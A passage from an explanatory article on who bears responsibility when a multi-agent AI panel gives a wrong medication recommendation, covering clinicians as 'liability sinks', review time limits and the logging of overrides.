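A panel of agents could make it harder for a clinician to disagree, since overruling "four specialists" sounds more reckless than overruling a computer program. A report that preserved the nephrology agent's objection would help, because our doctor could tell the patient, and later an investigator, that one of the agents had initially raised the same concern.

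### Tracing a mistake through several agents

Suppose our patient restarts apixaban on day seven, continues to take ibuprofen and bleeds again. The hospital had connected the panel to the prescribing record but not to the nurses' notes. The developer had designed a moderator that could keep the date despite an objection. Another company may have supplied the language model that wrote all the opinions. The doctor signed the order. Each could argue, with some justification, that someone else should have prevented the mistake.

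Nobody can sue or discipline an agent, so responsibility has to fall on the people and organisations behind it. Xie and colleagues explain that assigning responsibility is difficult because one agent's error can spread to others, and failures can arise from how agents interact, with no single component clearly at fault. They also cite research on human-AI teams in which people tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got the credit for successes.

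Human teams also share decisions, but an investigator who asks a nephrologist why she dropped her objection is likely to learn more from her answer than from one an AI agent generates.

Xie and colleagues list proposed remedies, including secure logs of the agents' actions, separate tests of each component, and formal rules that divide responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians. A log would show that the ibuprofen was never added to the agents' shared summary. But it wouldn't show whether the hospital or the developer should have added it, so it would help to agree on that before anyone is harmed.

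Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, reviewed 58 sources and identified accountability and liability as a leading concern. Their framework, adapted to Chinese healthcare, includes human oversight, defined responsibilities, records for auditors and ethics review. Only 12 of the sources were about systems that clearly acted as agents, and Li and colleagues present the framework as a proposal that hospitals still need to test.

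### A reviewer who takes the blame

Lawton and colleagues warn that companies may turn clinicians into "liability sinks" by adding them as a final checkpoint. The clinician could then absorb liability for decisions that developers and others made earlier, outside her control.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes the clinician as the "final filter" but also cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce work, but a tool saves less time if doctors check its output thoroughly.

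Suppose a doctor signs 40 recommendations a day, two of them wrong, and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking them all would take four hours. If the hospital gives her one hour, she can check ten. If she chooses those at random, she will on average sign three out of four wrong recommendations without checking them. Her signature makes her answerable for every recommendation she signs, although she had no time to prevent most of the mistakes. The hospital and the developer may also have less reason to fix the system if they expect her to take the blame.

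However, removing the named clinician could leave patients worse off. That clinician has a professional duty to the patient and can refuse to carry out a recommendation. An injured patient also knows whom to ask for an explanation and can complain without first working out which agent failed. If no clinician is named, the hospital, the developer and the model's supplier could each send the patient to one of the others.

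This is a good reason to name a responsible clinician, but not to make her bear the whole cost. The patient could complain through her, while the hospital or developer paid compensation for errors she had no reasonable chance of catching. If our doctor saw the rising creatinine and ignored it, she should answer for that. The ibuprofen is a harder case because it was in the nurse's note. Whether she should have found it depends on how much time she had and whether the report led her to think someone had already looked.

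### What would make review effective

A reviewer needs enough time, so hospitals should measure how long a proper check takes and limit the number of recommendations each clinician has to review. She must also be able to open the original record and the cited studies, not just the agents' summary of them. The screen should show which records the agents could not read, since she would have more reason to open the nurses' notes if she knew that no agent had seen them.

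The clinician needs the authority to reject a recommendation, change part of it or wait until she has examined the patient, without asking permission. Xie and colleagues review proposals that include requiring ways to override the AI and dissent from it, and making its actions reversible.

Hospitals should record each override, the reasons for it, and what happened to the patient. This would help them find faults in the panel and notice when review has become a formality. If a panel is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor catches half of its errors, she would override about ten of every 400 recommendations. If she has overridden none, either the panel is much better than that or she is missing most of its mistakes. Hospitals should also record the reasons for accepting advice, because otherwise only the doctors who disagree with the panel will leave written evidence that a lawyer could use against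 them.
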